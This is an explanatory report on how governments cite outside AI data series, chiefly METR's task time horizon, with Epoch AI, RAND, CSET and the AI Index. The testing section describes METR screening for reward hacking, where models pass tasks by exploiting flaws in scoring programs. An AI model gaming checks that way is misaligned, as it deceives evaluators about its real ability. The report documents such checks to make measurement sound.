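# METR, Epoch AI, RAND and Other Outside Data Series as Policy Evidence on AI

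## Which data series do governments cite on AI, and who makes them?

National statistics offices publish few figures on artificial intelligence (AI). They ask firms whether they use AI, but they don't regularly publish figures on how capable AI systems are, how much computation goes into building them, or what that computation costs. For those figures, government officials mostly turn to a small group of outside bodies: the nonprofits METR and Epoch AI, the think tank RAND, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which publishes the yearly AI Index. Many of the figures belong to a data series, a set of measurements that one body publishes and keeps updating.

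The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) is a useful example. The Council, a White House office that advises the US president on economics, published the paper on 21 January 2026 (Werner, *AI Could Accelerate Global Inequality, New White House Report Warns*, 2026). The title refers to the Industrial Revolution, when some economies pulled far ahead of the rest, and the Council asks whether AI could cause a second split of that kind. Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) describes the paper's main aim as documenting the gap between rich countries that can afford to invest in AI and poorer ones that may fall behind. The paper is also advocacy, and its last long section, "The Trump Revolution", lists the administration's policies and credits them with strengthening the American lead.

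The Council had a practical reason to look outside government. The forecasts it collected of AI's effect on the size of the economy run from about 1 percent to more than 45 percent, which is too wide a range to plan around. The standard official measure of technological progress, total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital), moves years after a technology arrives. So the Council looked for earlier signs in investment, performance and adoption. Its fourteen charts credit these sources:

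| Source credited | Charts | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, alone or with others | 8 | Computation used in training; cost of training; AI company revenue (three charts); large AI systems by country; computing clusters by country; hardware behind Chinese models |
| METR | 1 | Length of software tasks that AI completes half the time |
| Stanford AI Index, with the data firm Quid | 1 | Private investment by country |
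| Others | 4 | Funding of private AI companies; firms using AI; workers using AI; state spending announcements |

Only one of the fourteen is based on a US government survey, the Census Bureau's survey of businesses. The footnotes tilt the same way. Of 150, thirteen cite Epoch AI, six cite the AI Index and three cite METR. None cites RAND or CSET, whose work has mattered more in debates over biological weapons and export controls than in economics.

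### The five organisations

METR (pronounced "meter", for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began as ARC Evals, a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and split off in late 2023. Its best-known series tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI system is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's running page for the series, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists seventeen updates between March 2025 and May 2026. The updates are irregular because testing one model usually takes at least a week or two and METR skips some models. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty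 and colleagues (2026) published a bigger revision with METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes the revision to much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that says it was founded in 2021. Its central product is a database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems, going back to 1950, with the size, cost and training compute of each where Epoch can establish them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Epoch also keeps files on more than 500 computing clusters, chip sales, AI company revenue, and data centres, which it tracks through satellite images and building permits. Anyone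 may download and reuse the files with attribution. Epoch adds to them as information comes in, with no annual edition. It also publishes short dated analyses, which account for most of the Council's Epoch footnotes.

RAND is much older than METR and Epoch AI and covers many more subjects, including defence, health and education. It grew out of a research project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. The RAND work that comes up most often in AI policy is a red-team study, in which people played attackers to test whether AI helped them plan a biological attack. RAND released a first report in October 2023 and the results in January 2024. The study was a one-off, with no scheduled updates.

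Georgetown University founded CSET in 2019 as a policy research centre within its School of Foreign Service. CSET writes reports on the security side of new technology, especially semiconductors, China, and the people who work in AI and where they come from. It also builds datasets, and since 2022 it has offered many of them on a public site, the Emerging Technology Observatory. CSET updates these datasets at different intervals, so some can be much older than others.

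Stanford HAI also dates from 2019, but the AI Index started in 2017 as an offshoot of a long-running Stanford study of AI's effects. It comes out once a year, normally in spring, so in January 2026 the Council could use only the 2025 edition, whose investment figures stop at 2024.

### Measurements, compilations and single studies

Officials tend to cite these sources in the same form, with an organisation, a title and a date. But the sources differ and are prone to different errors.

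METR itself measures each model's time horizon, using its own tasks and scoring. The main worries are therefore whether the tasks or scoring changed between measurements and whether the tasks can still measure the most capable models. The second became a problem in May 2026, when METR added a warning that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

The AI Index mostly compiles figures that other people produced. Each figure is only as good as the original collector's work, and it can change when others republish it. The Council puts US private investment in AI in 2024 at $94 billion in one place and $109 billion in another, without comment, though both numbers originate with Quid. Inflation adjustment probably explains the difference, since $109 billion in 2024 dollars is about $94 billion in 2021 dollars, and the chart with the lower number lists the Bureau of Labor Statistics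 among its sources.

Epoch's model database is part compilation and part estimate. Some developers publish what they used to train a model, but many don't, so Epoch estimates the missing values from public information. Other compilations also draw on the database. Epoch AI lists the Stanford AI Index among the users of its research, and one of the Council's charts uses the database through Our World in Data, a website that republishes statistics. Two documents that cite different sources may therefore rely on the same estimate, so agreement between them can be weaker confirmation than it appears.

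RAND's red-team study used one design, one group of participants and the AI models available at the time, so its results don't change when a better model comes out. Epoch produces single studies too, such as the September 2025 estimate that Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, which the Council quotes. The organisation's name therefore isn't enough to tell whether a figure comes from a single study or a regularly updated series.

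The Council's figures on training compute show how easily these kinds of source get mixed. It writes that training compute has grown about 4-fold a year since 2010, citing an Epoch article from May 2024. A page later it gives the growth since 2012 as more than a billion-fold, citing Epoch's live database, dated 6 January 2026. The article was a finished analysis, by then almost twenty months old, while the database was two weeks old and still changing.

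### Versions, ranges and doubling times

Versioned data come in numbered or dated releases with a record of what changed. METR's time horizon series is a good example. METR (2026) released version 1.1 on 29 January 2026, eight days after the Council's paper. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, switched to different testing software, and printed the old and new estimates side by side. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. With this record, a reader can tell that the Council's chart shows version 1.0. Epoch's database changes continually, so a reader needs an access date to know which version was used, and the Council gave one.

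A confidence interval is the range of values that the data leave plausible for an estimate. METR computes it by randomly resampling its tasks and test runs many times and measuring how much the estimate changes. For Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model on the Council's chart, version 1.0 gave a time horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes (under two hours to about 21). Version 1.1 gave 320 minutes, with a narrower interval from 170 to 729, but METR still calls the intervals "very wide". They are wide largely because few of METR's tasks are long enough to challenge the best models.

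Doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. Analysts usually plot the logarithm of the quantity against the date, which turns steady exponential growth into a straight line, and calculate the doubling time from the slope. A quantity that doubles every *T* days multiplies by 2^(365/*T*) in a year, so Epoch's 4-fold yearly growth in training compute is equivalent to a doubling every six months.

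METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double depends heavily on where the trend line starts. In version 1.1, the doubling time is 196 days if the line begins in 2019, 131 days if it begins in 2023, and 89 days if it begins in 2024. For models before 2023, METR had to reuse its older estimates. These doubling times imply growth of roughly 3.6, 7 and 17 times a year, all from the same release, so a doubling time is nearly meaningless without the period it covers. The Council did give the period for METR's figure, a doubling "every 7 months for the past 6 years", but left out the uncertainty interval, which in version 1.0 ran from 162 to 223 days.

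### What peer review these works have had

In peer review, outside experts chosen by a journal or conference check a paper before publication. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly without waiting for review. Preprints are normal in AI research because the field moves faster than journals do, and many are reviewed later, so a paper's "unrefereed" status is often temporary.

METR's time-horizon paper first appeared as a preprint, which Kwa, its first author, posted on 18 March 2025. METR's blog post followed a day later. The refereed version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), appeared that December in the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The blog post was titled "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks", and adding "Software" usefully narrows the claim. All three of the Council's METR footnotes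 lead to the blog post, although by January 2026 the Council could have cited the refereed paper for the same seven-month figure.

That review covers the method and the models METR had tested by the time of the paper, but not the results METR has added since. The Council's chart includes some of those later results, such as the one for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR put on its page on 19 December 2025, after the conference. A single chart can therefore mix points that referees have seen with points that only METR's staff have checked.

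Peer review is more mixed among the other four. Epoch AI accurately describes its output as "peer-reviewed and working papers". An early study of trends in training compute appeared at a refereed conference on neural networks in 2022, but Epoch itself publishes the database and short analyses, which the Council used most. RAND has its reports reviewed before release, which is a real check but differs from a journal's because RAND picks the reviewers. CSET and Stanford HAI also publish mostly through their own channels. There is no obvious journal for a compilation like the AI Index, though many of the results it collects come from refereed papers.

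Outside the AI data, the Council cites plenty of refereed work, such as articles in the *American Economic Review* and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* on road traffic, railways and earlier automation. But of the nine estimates it lists of AI's effect on the size of the economy, it cites only one from a journal, by Cristian Alonso and colleagues in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*. The others come from consultancies, a bank, a university budget model and working papers.

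## What does METR's time horizon measure?

A time horizon expresses a model's results on a set of tasks as a length of human working time. METR wanted such a scale because an ordinary benchmark that challenges one generation of models is often too easy for the next, and no single test gives a useful score to both GPT-2, from 2019, and a model released six years later. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that introduced the measure, rates each task by the time a skilled human needs to complete it. METR then looks for the task length at which a model starts to fail more often than it succeeds.

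The time horizon only works as a measure if models fail more on longer tasks, and they do. When Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all their models on each task, the logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation in that average between tasks. METR's blog post of the same title (2025) suggests this is because AI agents often have the skills and knowledge for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

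### The tasks and the people who time them

The first set of tasks, version 1.0, had 170 of them, from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people anywhere from one minute to around 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research tasks in machine learning, all set at eight hours. The remaining 66 were single steps of software work lasting 1 to 30 seconds, which METR wrote so that it could place the weakest early models on the scale. Some examples from the preprint:

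| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming for 30 times faster, by writing code for a graphics chip |

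Each task comes with written instructions, any files needed to start, and a program that scores the result. The instructions must be enough for an outsider to do the task. METR keeps most of the tasks private because training a model on them, even by accident, would spoil the test.

METR measured how long the HCAST tasks take by paying professionals to do them. The professionals had about five years' relevant experience on average, and most had attended universities ranked in the world's top 100. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. About 460 attempts produced 286 usable successes. METR's own staff timed the tasks that last seconds.

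A task's official length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. For 21 HCAST tasks with no successful attempt, METR's researchers estimated the length themselves. In a January 2026 METR note, one of the preprint's main authors estimates that ordinary averages would make the official lengths about 25% longer, and that treating a failed attempt as a sign that the task takes longer would also raise them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the outside analyst ErnestScribbler estimated that the second change would raise the horizons themselves by 28–47%.

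### How METR tests a model

A language model on its own only produces text, so METR connects it to a scaffold, software that lets the model run commands on a computer and see the results. Staff adjust this set-up on a small group of practice tasks. They then run the model on each task in the main suite six times, according to METR's current description (the preprint used about eight runs). Each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model can process.

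METR next looks for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Other language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag more by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which scores to change. Reviewers also check whether the model had a large enough text allowance, because a model that runs out partway can look weaker than it is.

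METR scores every run as either a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, it sets a pass mark at roughly human level, so a model that completes most of a hard research task usually gets no credit. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that a model that is good at building crosswords, one of the HCAST families, doesn't gain too much from that one skill.

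### The curve

For each model, METR now has a long list of tasks, each with a human time and a success rate. It fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that runs from near 100% for very short tasks down towards zero for very long ones:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* is the slope, which sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *t*/*h* is 1, so the formula gives one half whatever the slope.

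Kwa and colleagues adapted the curve from item response theory, a method for analysing exams. Examiners use it to estimate how hard a question is from who gets it right. METR instead bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, so it can express the time horizon in minutes and hours.

OpenAI's GPT-5 makes a good worked example. METR measured it in August 2025, on version 1.0, and put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, noted from METR's report. Those two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve. If success is 80% at 25 minutes, then (25/137)^*b* must equal 1/4, so

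*b* = ln 4 / ln(137/25) = 1.386 / 1.701 ≈ 0.815

and the formula then gives a prediction for a task of any length:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The curve declines fairly gently, with no sharp drop at 2 hours 17 minutes. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 43%. GPT-5 fails about 10% of ten-minute tasks and finishes about 25% of eight-hour tasks, so "it can do two-hour tasks" overstates its reliability on shorter tasks and understates what it can do on longer ones.

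The predictions are also less certain than they look in a table. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5's 50% horizon ran from 68 to 281 minutes. With the slope held at 0.815, that interval implies a success rate between 17% and 39% on eight-hour tasks. The later estimate of 214 minutes, from version 1.1, implies 34% at the same slope.

A 50% success rate at a given task length can combine tasks the model always completes with tasks it always fails. METR found that on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone deciding whether to use the model would benefit greatly from knowing which group a job falls into, but the time horizon doesn't provide that information.

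METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which seems closer to what an employer or a regulator would want. It is much shorter than the 50% horizon. In the preprint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. METR calculates both from the same fitted curve, which has only two parameters, so results on very long tasks can affect the 80% horizon. If a new model improves on very long tasks and stays the same on short ones, the curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model hasn't got worse at any task.

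METR's data can't support time horizons at higher reliability levels, such as the 99% horizon of about half a minute that the formula gives for GPT-5. METR's January note estimates that a real measurement would need around 300 very varied tasks at each length. Almost none of them could be faulty, because no model could reach 99% if even 2% of the tasks were broken. Some work, where errors are serious and hard to spot, is only worth handing to a model that succeeds at least 98% of the time.

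### What the number leaves out

Time horizons are measured by how long tasks take people. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go. It doesn't publish the AI times because they vary so much with the company hosting the model. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them side by side. METR's idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who knows what came before can understand.

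The humans also start with only the instructions, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer rather than someone who has worked on the project for years. Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix real issues in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. At that rate, a task that METR would count as two hours could take an insider 7 to 24 minutes. In the same experiment, the AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

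The tasks are also neater than much real work. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work messy, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time, and counted how many each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. The average was 3.2, and no task had more than 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among HCAST tasks of the same length, each extra feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. But the messier tasks did not show slower progress over time, which is some evidence that messiness shortens the horizon without changing how fast it grows. I put limited weight on that because no task in the suite was as messy as an ordinary research project.

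The field of work affects the horizon even more. Nearly all of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the same method elsewhere, it found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a screen and clicking, partly because the models process images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours on METR's tasks, but the January note puts its horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. Even within software, the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI.

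### The suites and their ceiling

The January 2026 suite, version 1.1, was mostly meant to include more long tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others, so the top of the scale depends largely on judgements of how long a person would take.

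The new testing software also had some effect. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. METR attributes most of the difference between the two versions to the new tasks and to chance.

The extra tasks helped only briefly. By the end of February, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described version 1.1 as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could already do most of its tasks. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May, the day it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

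To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that length, including many that the model fails. Once a model passes almost every task, its 50% point lies near or beyond the longest tasks, and a handful of failures determine where its success curve crosses 50%.

A rough calculation shows how imprecise an estimate from a few dozen tasks can be. Suppose a model would pass half of all possible tasks of a certain length, and the suite contains 31 such tasks. Depending on which tasks are included, the measured pass rate would often be off by 9 percentage points, and occasionally by 18. If the pass rate falls with task length as gradually as GPT-5's does, an 18-point error changes the horizon by a factor of about 2.5. Running the model more times on the same tasks wouldn't help much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the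 choice of tasks.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, added in February 2026, had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is less than a working day, and the upper end is more than a week and a half of full-time work, about twice as long as the longest task in the original suite. The upper end is a guess about tasks nobody had given the model. Statistical details also matter more for horizons this long. METR noted in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that correcting a mistake in its own analysis had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

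Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the individual figures. All the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy suite raises every estimate. Even so, according to the January note, it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues introduced the third suite, TH2, whose much longer tasks let it measure considerably longer time horizons. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At 40 hours, that is two and a half times the length at which METR had stopped trusting version 1.1. Longer tasks also make it more expensive to pay several people to do each one, and the update's title describes capabilities as "getting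 harder to measure".

### Tasks that need judgement

All the suites up to version 1.1 contain only tasks that a program can mark, and adding longer tasks doesn't remove that limit. Developers can train models directly on such tasks through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a problem many times and an automatic check rewards the attempts that work. METR's January note points out that automatically graded tasks will therefore tend to overstate how well models do at ordinary work. METR had seen signs of this in an earlier follow-up, where agents' results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

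For the November update, METR therefore added tasks that require judgement, chosen because they bear on whether AI could automate AI research. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, the kind of work METR does itself. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

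METR still found progress on the first task, designing evaluations. It rated newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with a count of zero useful designs, unless the bar was lower than "useful". In Faisal's harsher summary, no model clears the bar on judgement-heavy work. An official who reads only one of these accounts could conclude either that models have just reached an acceptable standard or that they haven't.

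The evidence is also thinner than for the main time horizon in other ways. The evaluation-design result depends on the opinions of METR's own staff, who are experts in this work and may judge it strictly. Two tasks don't provide a range of difficulty to fit a curve to, so the results can't be converted into hours. The finding does agree with OpenAI's report two days earlier that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about how to interpret that gap. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work. Matt Putz, who worked on the update at METR, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

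## How do officials describe the METR figures, and where do they go wrong?

METR defines the time horizon as the "task duration (measured by human expert completion time)" at which it predicts an AI agent will succeed "with a given level of reliability". A short description can easily omit the use of human working time, the success rate, the restriction to software tasks or the uncertainty interval. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review found that people often misinterpreted the original plot because its measures are complex.

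Several officials used METR's work in the first seven months of 2026. The Council of Economic Advisers did so in its January paper. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank forum, used METR's doubling times to argue that central banks should prepare for surprises; she is the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. On 17 July, staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published a guide to public data on AI and the economy, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, with METR's series as its first chart. Their wording compares with METR's definition like this:

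| Source | Exact words | Human time | Success rate | Software | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, text | "length of tasks that AI are able to successfully complete" | No | No | No | No |
| Council, chart title | "Lengths of Software Engineering Tasks that AI Can Complete with 50% Success Rate" | Yes, on the axis | Yes | Yes | No |
| Breeden | "the length of software task the latest AI models could complete" | No | No | Yes | No |
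| Soto and colleagues | "the time it takes a human expert to perform a task" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Left out, with a note |

The Council of Economic Advisers describes METR's measure accurately in a chart but not in the accompanying text. In the text, the Council writes that task length has been "doubling every 7 months for the past 6 years" and omits both the 50% success rate and the restriction to software tasks. The chart's title includes both, and its axis gives hours "for Human Engineer", so the Council's staff probably understood the measure and shortened it too much. The first title of METR's own paper also omitted both, although Kwa and colleagues put the 50% into the name of the metric in their abstract.

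Of the three, the Federal Reserve note describes the METR figures best. Soto and colleagues explain the success rate and the time humans take, say that the tasks are in software engineering and machine learning, and describe under the chart how a fitted curve gives the 50% point. They are vaguer about the trend, which they describe as a doubling "roughly every several months".

### The success rate

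Leaving out the 50% success rate makes little difference to a claim about growth. METR says the trends for the 50% and 80% horizons are very similar, so the Council's seven-month doubling time would be roughly right at either rate.

It makes a large difference to anyone deciding what work to hand over. A reader who knows only that AI can "successfully complete" five-hour tasks might expect Claude Opus 4.5 to finish a five-hour job that a firm gives it. In its January note, METR (2026) warns that a 50% horizon of some number of hours doesn't mean that people can delegate all shorter tasks.

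Quoting the 80% horizon instead only partly solves the problem. In its March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) reported that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. For example, changes of that size would take GPT-5's 50% horizon from 137 minutes to about 89, and its 80% horizon from 25 minutes to 50. The model would look more dependable on short tasks and less impressive on long ones. An official who relies on the 80% figure is therefore using a number that could be off by a factor of two because of the choice of curve alone.

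How much the success rate matters also depends on who bears the consequences of failure. Breeden's most pressing worry is cyberattacks, and an attacker can often try again. GPT-5 sometimes or always succeeded on about two thirds of the tasks near its time horizon, so an attacker with unlimited retries could get through about that many, and "could complete" is a fair description. Breeden also discusses AI agents that trade in financial markets or make payments for customers, where one failure can cost someone money. She doesn't base any claim about those agents' reliability on METR, so leaving out the 50% success rate doesn't undermine her conclusions. But a regulator using her sentence to decide whether agents were ready to make payments would need to include that rate.

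### Hours of human work and hours alone

After giving the doubling time, the Council adds that AI "is becoming better able to manage larger and larger projects on its own". This is close to a misreading that METR corrects in the first answer on its list of common questions, which says the horizon isn't how long an agent can act autonomously. The agents do work without help during METR's tests, so "on its own" is narrowly correct. But they usually finish several times faster than people, so a five-hour horizon may mean about an hour of machine time.

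An official planning human oversight who took a five-hour horizon to mean five hours of unattended running might schedule a check after three hours, by which time the agent could have finished unchecked. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not the agent's running time, so it can't be used to schedule checks.

"Projects" overstates METR's figures more than "on its own" does. METR's tasks are self-contained, and none involves going back and forth with a person, which most months-long projects require. According to the January note, even a three-year horizon in METR's data wouldn't show whether a model could do a person's job completely independently or would need a manager's usual feedback. The note also says that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because a more capable model may fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix.

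The Council qualifies its claim just before giving the doubling time, saying that agents can't yet carry out substantive projects by themselves or fully replace a remote executive assistant. The whole paragraph gives a more modest picture of AI agents than its last sentence does alone.

### Software, other work and the wider economy

The more serious of the Council's two omissions is that it doesn't say the figures are limited to software tasks, because the paper is about the whole economy. The paper's own example is a remote executive assistant, who spends much of the day looking at a screen and clicking. Time horizons for that kind of work are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, which would reduce Claude Opus 4.5's 289 minutes to between three and seven. An economist who applied the software figure to office work in general would expect much faster job losses than the evidence supports.

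Results vary within software too. OpenAI built a benchmark called SWE-Lancer from paid software jobs, and METR's January note reports that a job's price did not correlate with whether models succeeded at it. Price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs, so METR's central pattern, that longer tasks are harder for AI, should have appeared. The note's author didn't know why it hadn't.

*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, a commentary on the original study, says that many readers among the wider public made the same leap, taking the study to predict that AI would be able to automate much of the economy within five years. That prediction would follow only if the results carried over from technical tasks to everything a person can do remotely, which the study didn't test.

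Soto and colleagues avoid this mistake. They write that "whether it expands to other work remains to be seen", and they separate what AI can do from what is worth paying for. To replace a whole workflow, a firm has to connect the AI to its own systems, a one-off cost that is hard to observe, and then pay each time it runs the model. A time horizon includes neither cost. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, made a similar distinction without using METR's data. He said that a new model now lasts three to four months before the next one, which "does not tell us how rapidly AI will shift the productivity numbers" (Bruce 2026, *BoE's Bailey says AI productivity boost may take time to emerge*).

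Elsewhere in the Federal Reserve, Governor Barr used the METR study less carefully. In his speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) said that AI is already changing "the pace of computer coding, especially by the biggest tech firms themselves". The footnote cites the original METR study alongside an article in The Economist about drug discovery. METR didn't measure the pace of coding at any company. According to the January note, researchers who wanted to turn a time horizon into a speed-up would have to record how long people spend prompting, waiting for and checking the AI, perhaps from screen recordings.

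Barr's claim could still be true, and his speech had better evidence for part of it. He said AI tools helped halve the time needed for a Federal Reserve project to update hundreds of databases. This is only one project, and he gave no details of the comparison, but it does concern time saved at work. The wrong footnote also didn't affect his conclusion, drawn from economic studies, that research so far fits a scenario of gradual adoption better than one of mass job losses.

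The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes a similar measure well. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers the length of cybersecurity tasks, "expressed as how long they would take a human expert". This wording keeps readers from mistaking human hours for machine hours, and "cyber tasks" limits the claim to one field. The wording may be so exact because the figures come from the institute's own tests.

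### Missing intervals

Neither the Council nor the Federal Reserve staff plotted METR's confidence intervals. The vertical axis of the Council's chart stops at six hours, but the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, the highest point, reaches about 20. The January note says its author had no idea whether the model's "true" horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

Soto and colleagues state under their chart that "95% confidence intervals around estimates are not shown". The chart stops at GPT-5.4, from March 2026, so it leaves out Claude Mythos Preview. Omitting it kept an unreliable point off the chart but also made the best models look less capable than they were.

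Even without the intervals, a reader can see that horizons have grown since 2019, because the growth covers several orders of magnitude and an error of a factor of two or three is small by comparison. The intervals matter more when someone compares two recent models or asks whether a model has passed a particular threshold. For example, if a rule applied to any model that could do a full eight-hour day's work, METR's result couldn't settle whether it applied to Claude Opus 4.5. The model's estimated horizon is 289 minutes, but eight hours is well inside its interval.

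### Trends read as forecasts

METR fits a trend to past models, and officials mostly recognize that whether the trend will continue is a separate question. Soto and colleagues reasonably make their projection conditional, writing that at the current pace "a full workweek of agentic tasks could be achieved within years" and adding that the pace might not last.

It was also much too loose. The table below starts from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes on METR's version 1.1, and extends that version's three trend lines. The last column uses 167 hours, METR's figure for a month of work.

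| Trend line begins | Doubling time | 40-hour horizon | 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | June 2027 | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | December 2026 | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | August 2026 | February 2027 |

Even the slowest line reaches a working week eleven months after the Federal Reserve note. It actually took about four. Faisal reported in November that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models had reached that length, a date between those given by the two faster lines. The match is only approximate because METR measured these models on its new set of tasks. Still, an official who read "within years" in July and put off planning would have had very little time.

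Breeden assigns METR's growth rates to the wrong periods. She says that task length doubled every seven months "in 2019" and that by 2024 this had sped up to about four. METR had only one model from 2019, GPT-2, which is not enough to calculate a growth rate. The seven-month figure is an average over 2019 to 2025. Because that average includes the faster recent years, earlier doublings must have taken longer than seven months. Her four-month figure comes from METR's version 1.1, where it is the trend from 2023; the trend from 2024 is about three months. She therefore understated the acceleration at both ends, and the correct figures would have strengthened her advice to expect more surprises.

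METR has encouraged people to project its trend forward. The January note lists 2030, when the long-run trend would reach a month of work, among the study's most important results. It also warns that such dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. In one well-known model of AI timelines, changing a single assumption about whether doublings get faster moves the forecast for the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

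### Does the slope matter more than the level?

A common defence of METR's figures is that most of these errors affect estimates of individual models' horizons, while policy depends on how fast horizons grow. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for general readers, argues that it hardly matters whether a model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours, and that policymakers should watch the slope. METR also said in its January note that the long-run slope mattered more than any single model's result.

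ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis with different treatments of the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. If METR's human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Even so, if the horizons were wrong by a factor of two, the projected date for reaching any given horizon would move by only one doubling time, or about three to six and a half months at METR's rates.

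But the choice of slope moves the dates further than that. In the table, a month-long horizon arrives in February 2027 on the fastest line and in July 2028 on the slowest, almost a year and a half later. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time doesn't depend much on how METR handles the human times, but this doesn't show whether the rate stays the same over the years.

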